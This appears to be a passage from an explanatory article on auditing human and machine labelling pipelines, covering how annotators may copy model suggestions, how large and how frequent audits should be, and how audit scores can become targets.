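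Hardy also measured how much of the variation in ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers, rather than the particular lesson, the rater or chance. For the quality of teachers' explanations, this share was 15% for human raters and 0% for the trained models, although the models had matched individual raters better (0.46 compared with 0.27). Hardy suspects the models had picked up speech patterns that go with high scores but have little to do with explaining well.

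Hardy also compared ratings of different lessons taught by the same teacher, correcting for noise. If a model's ratings reflect good teaching, they should broadly match human ratings of the same teacher, even when the ratings come from different lessons. Of the four aspects Hardy examined most closely, the trained models did as well as people on two and worse on explanations, and the result for the fourth was unclear. Other tests found racial bias in both human and machine ratings.

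For some aspects, the models still looked useful. Hardy estimates that one school administrator observing two lessons with the help of several trained models could produce ratings as dependable as those of two administrators observing five lessons each, with 80% fewer observations. Adding ratings from GPT models that another team prompted in 2023 would have made the human ratings worse. Hardy projected these effects from the measured variation rather than testing them in a school, and advises against using any of the models in practice yet. If the raters share a bias, a model trained on their ratings will reproduce it.

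### Warning signs that need few labels

Some warning signs are easy enough to monitor continuously. The clearest is agreement that rises while accuracy on the audit sample stays flat or falls. Two audits of only 50 items each would detect a drop as large as the one in the copying model, from 94% to 70%, about 90% of the time.

This comparison detects when a team has settled on a shared rule or cue. It misses mistakes the auditors also make and declines too small for the sample to reveal. Flat accuracy isn't always a problem, since the annotators may be copying a good cue.

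Managers can also check whether the mix of labels moves towards the model's, which requires no trusted labels. Suppose people working alone mark 20% of comments abusive and the model marks 10%. If the annotators' share falls to 13% after they start seeing the model's suggestions, it has moved 70% of the way to the model's. Such a shift can be a sign of anchoring or widespread chatbot use, but the comments may also have become milder, or the suggestions may have corrected annotators who were too strict. The check also misses copying when people and the model use each label equally often but on different comments, because the totals don't change.

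To measure the model's influence more directly, a manager can hide its suggestions on a random share of items. Suppose annotators match the model on 62% of comments when they work blind and 81% when they see its answer. If they either copy the answer or ignore it, then

share of copying = (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 50%

This gap reveals anchoring even when the totals don't change. It can't show whether the influence is harmful without trusted labels for both groups. It also doesn't reveal when annotators who should be working blind secretly consult a similar model.

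### Where views legitimately differ

If 30% of readers find a joke offensive, an audit by one expert will hide that, just as a majority vote does. The auditors need to ask a fresh random sample of readers and compare the share who find the joke offensive with the share in the dataset. With ten labels for one joke, the margin of error is almost 30 percentage points either way. Averaging over many jokes is much more precise, but errors on individual jokes can cancel out.

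Tests of whether a model can replace human annotators can also favour the majority view. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different opinions. Models that followed the larger group often passed, while models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger one dominated. They propose running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group. If group membership is unknown, a stricter version of the test also rejects models that raise agreement by more than the allowed margin, because such models would hide real variation.

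Chew and colleagues suggest using their model of labelling errors to help decide whether to combine labels, model each annotator separately or predict the whole spread of labels. Keeping every original label costs almost nothing and lets a team postpone that decision.

### How large and how frequent

The comment-labelling company's error rate rose from 8% to 13% between January and June. If the specialists had checked 300 comments from each month, they would have had about a 50% chance of detecting a rise of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Checking 500 from each month, the sample size Klie and colleagues recommend, would have raised the chance to nearly 75%, and reaching 80% would have taken about 590.

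Accurate machine labels can reduce these numbers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many trusted labels a study needs alongside a given number of predictions. When the predictions contain no useful information, these reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas. Planners who treat predictions as trusted labels will collect too few trusted labels.

Deciding whether a model can replace an annotator seems to take fewer items. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, their test accepted 88% of the models that were better than the annotators when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. But 100 items are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, since an estimate of 10% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

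There is much less evidence on how often to audit. In *TeachPro* (2026), annotators rating student comments about teaching scored a set of standard samples after every 50 comments to keep their standards from drifting. This is an example of frequent checking, but it isn't evidence that 50 is the right interval. Annotators may also come to remember the samples if the samples never change.

Splitting an audit into smaller parts reduces its precision only slightly. A company that can afford 600 audit labels a quarter could check 200 a month and pool them for its quarterly estimate. If the error rate jumped from 8% to 20%, a monthly check would detect it about 94% of the time, without waiting for the end of the quarter. An extra audit also makes sense after any change to the guidelines, the model or how annotators are paid, because each can alter the kinds of mistakes annotators make.

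### Costs, delays and new targets

Trusted labels are expensive, and the cost recurs. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess language models on executive decisions, notes that another group of experts would produce different numbers. Testing newer models also becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable, because a developer can't easily tell whether a new model is better or the new experts are more generous.

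Real outcomes can sometimes replace expert opinion. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that education researchers should judge labels partly by whether they help students learn. Tutoring labelled as good would then need to improve students' results, however well annotators agree on the label. But exam results may arrive months after the labelling, when the guidelines and the model have changed. Exam results also depend on many things besides the tutoring, so a small improvement in the labels could easily go unnoticed.

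An audit score can also become a target once people are rewarded for it. Suppose the comment-labelling company starts paying a bonus when the specialists find few errors. Managers may then choose lenient specialists or invite the specialists to the monthly meetings. If the specialists gradually adopt the swear-word rule, the audit is no longer independent of the labelling process, and the measured error rate falls while annotators keep missing the same veiled insults.

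Paying annotators for matching trusted labels creates some of this pressure, so the items that determine pay should be separate from those that measure the pipeline. Trusted items that developers use to decide when to stop training a model should also be separate from those that measure the pipeline. The company could also have outside specialists, who have never attended its meetings, relabel part of each audit without seeing the earlier labels. If they find 13% of labels wrong and the regular auditors found 8%, the two groups need to compare their reasons before the company pays the bonus.
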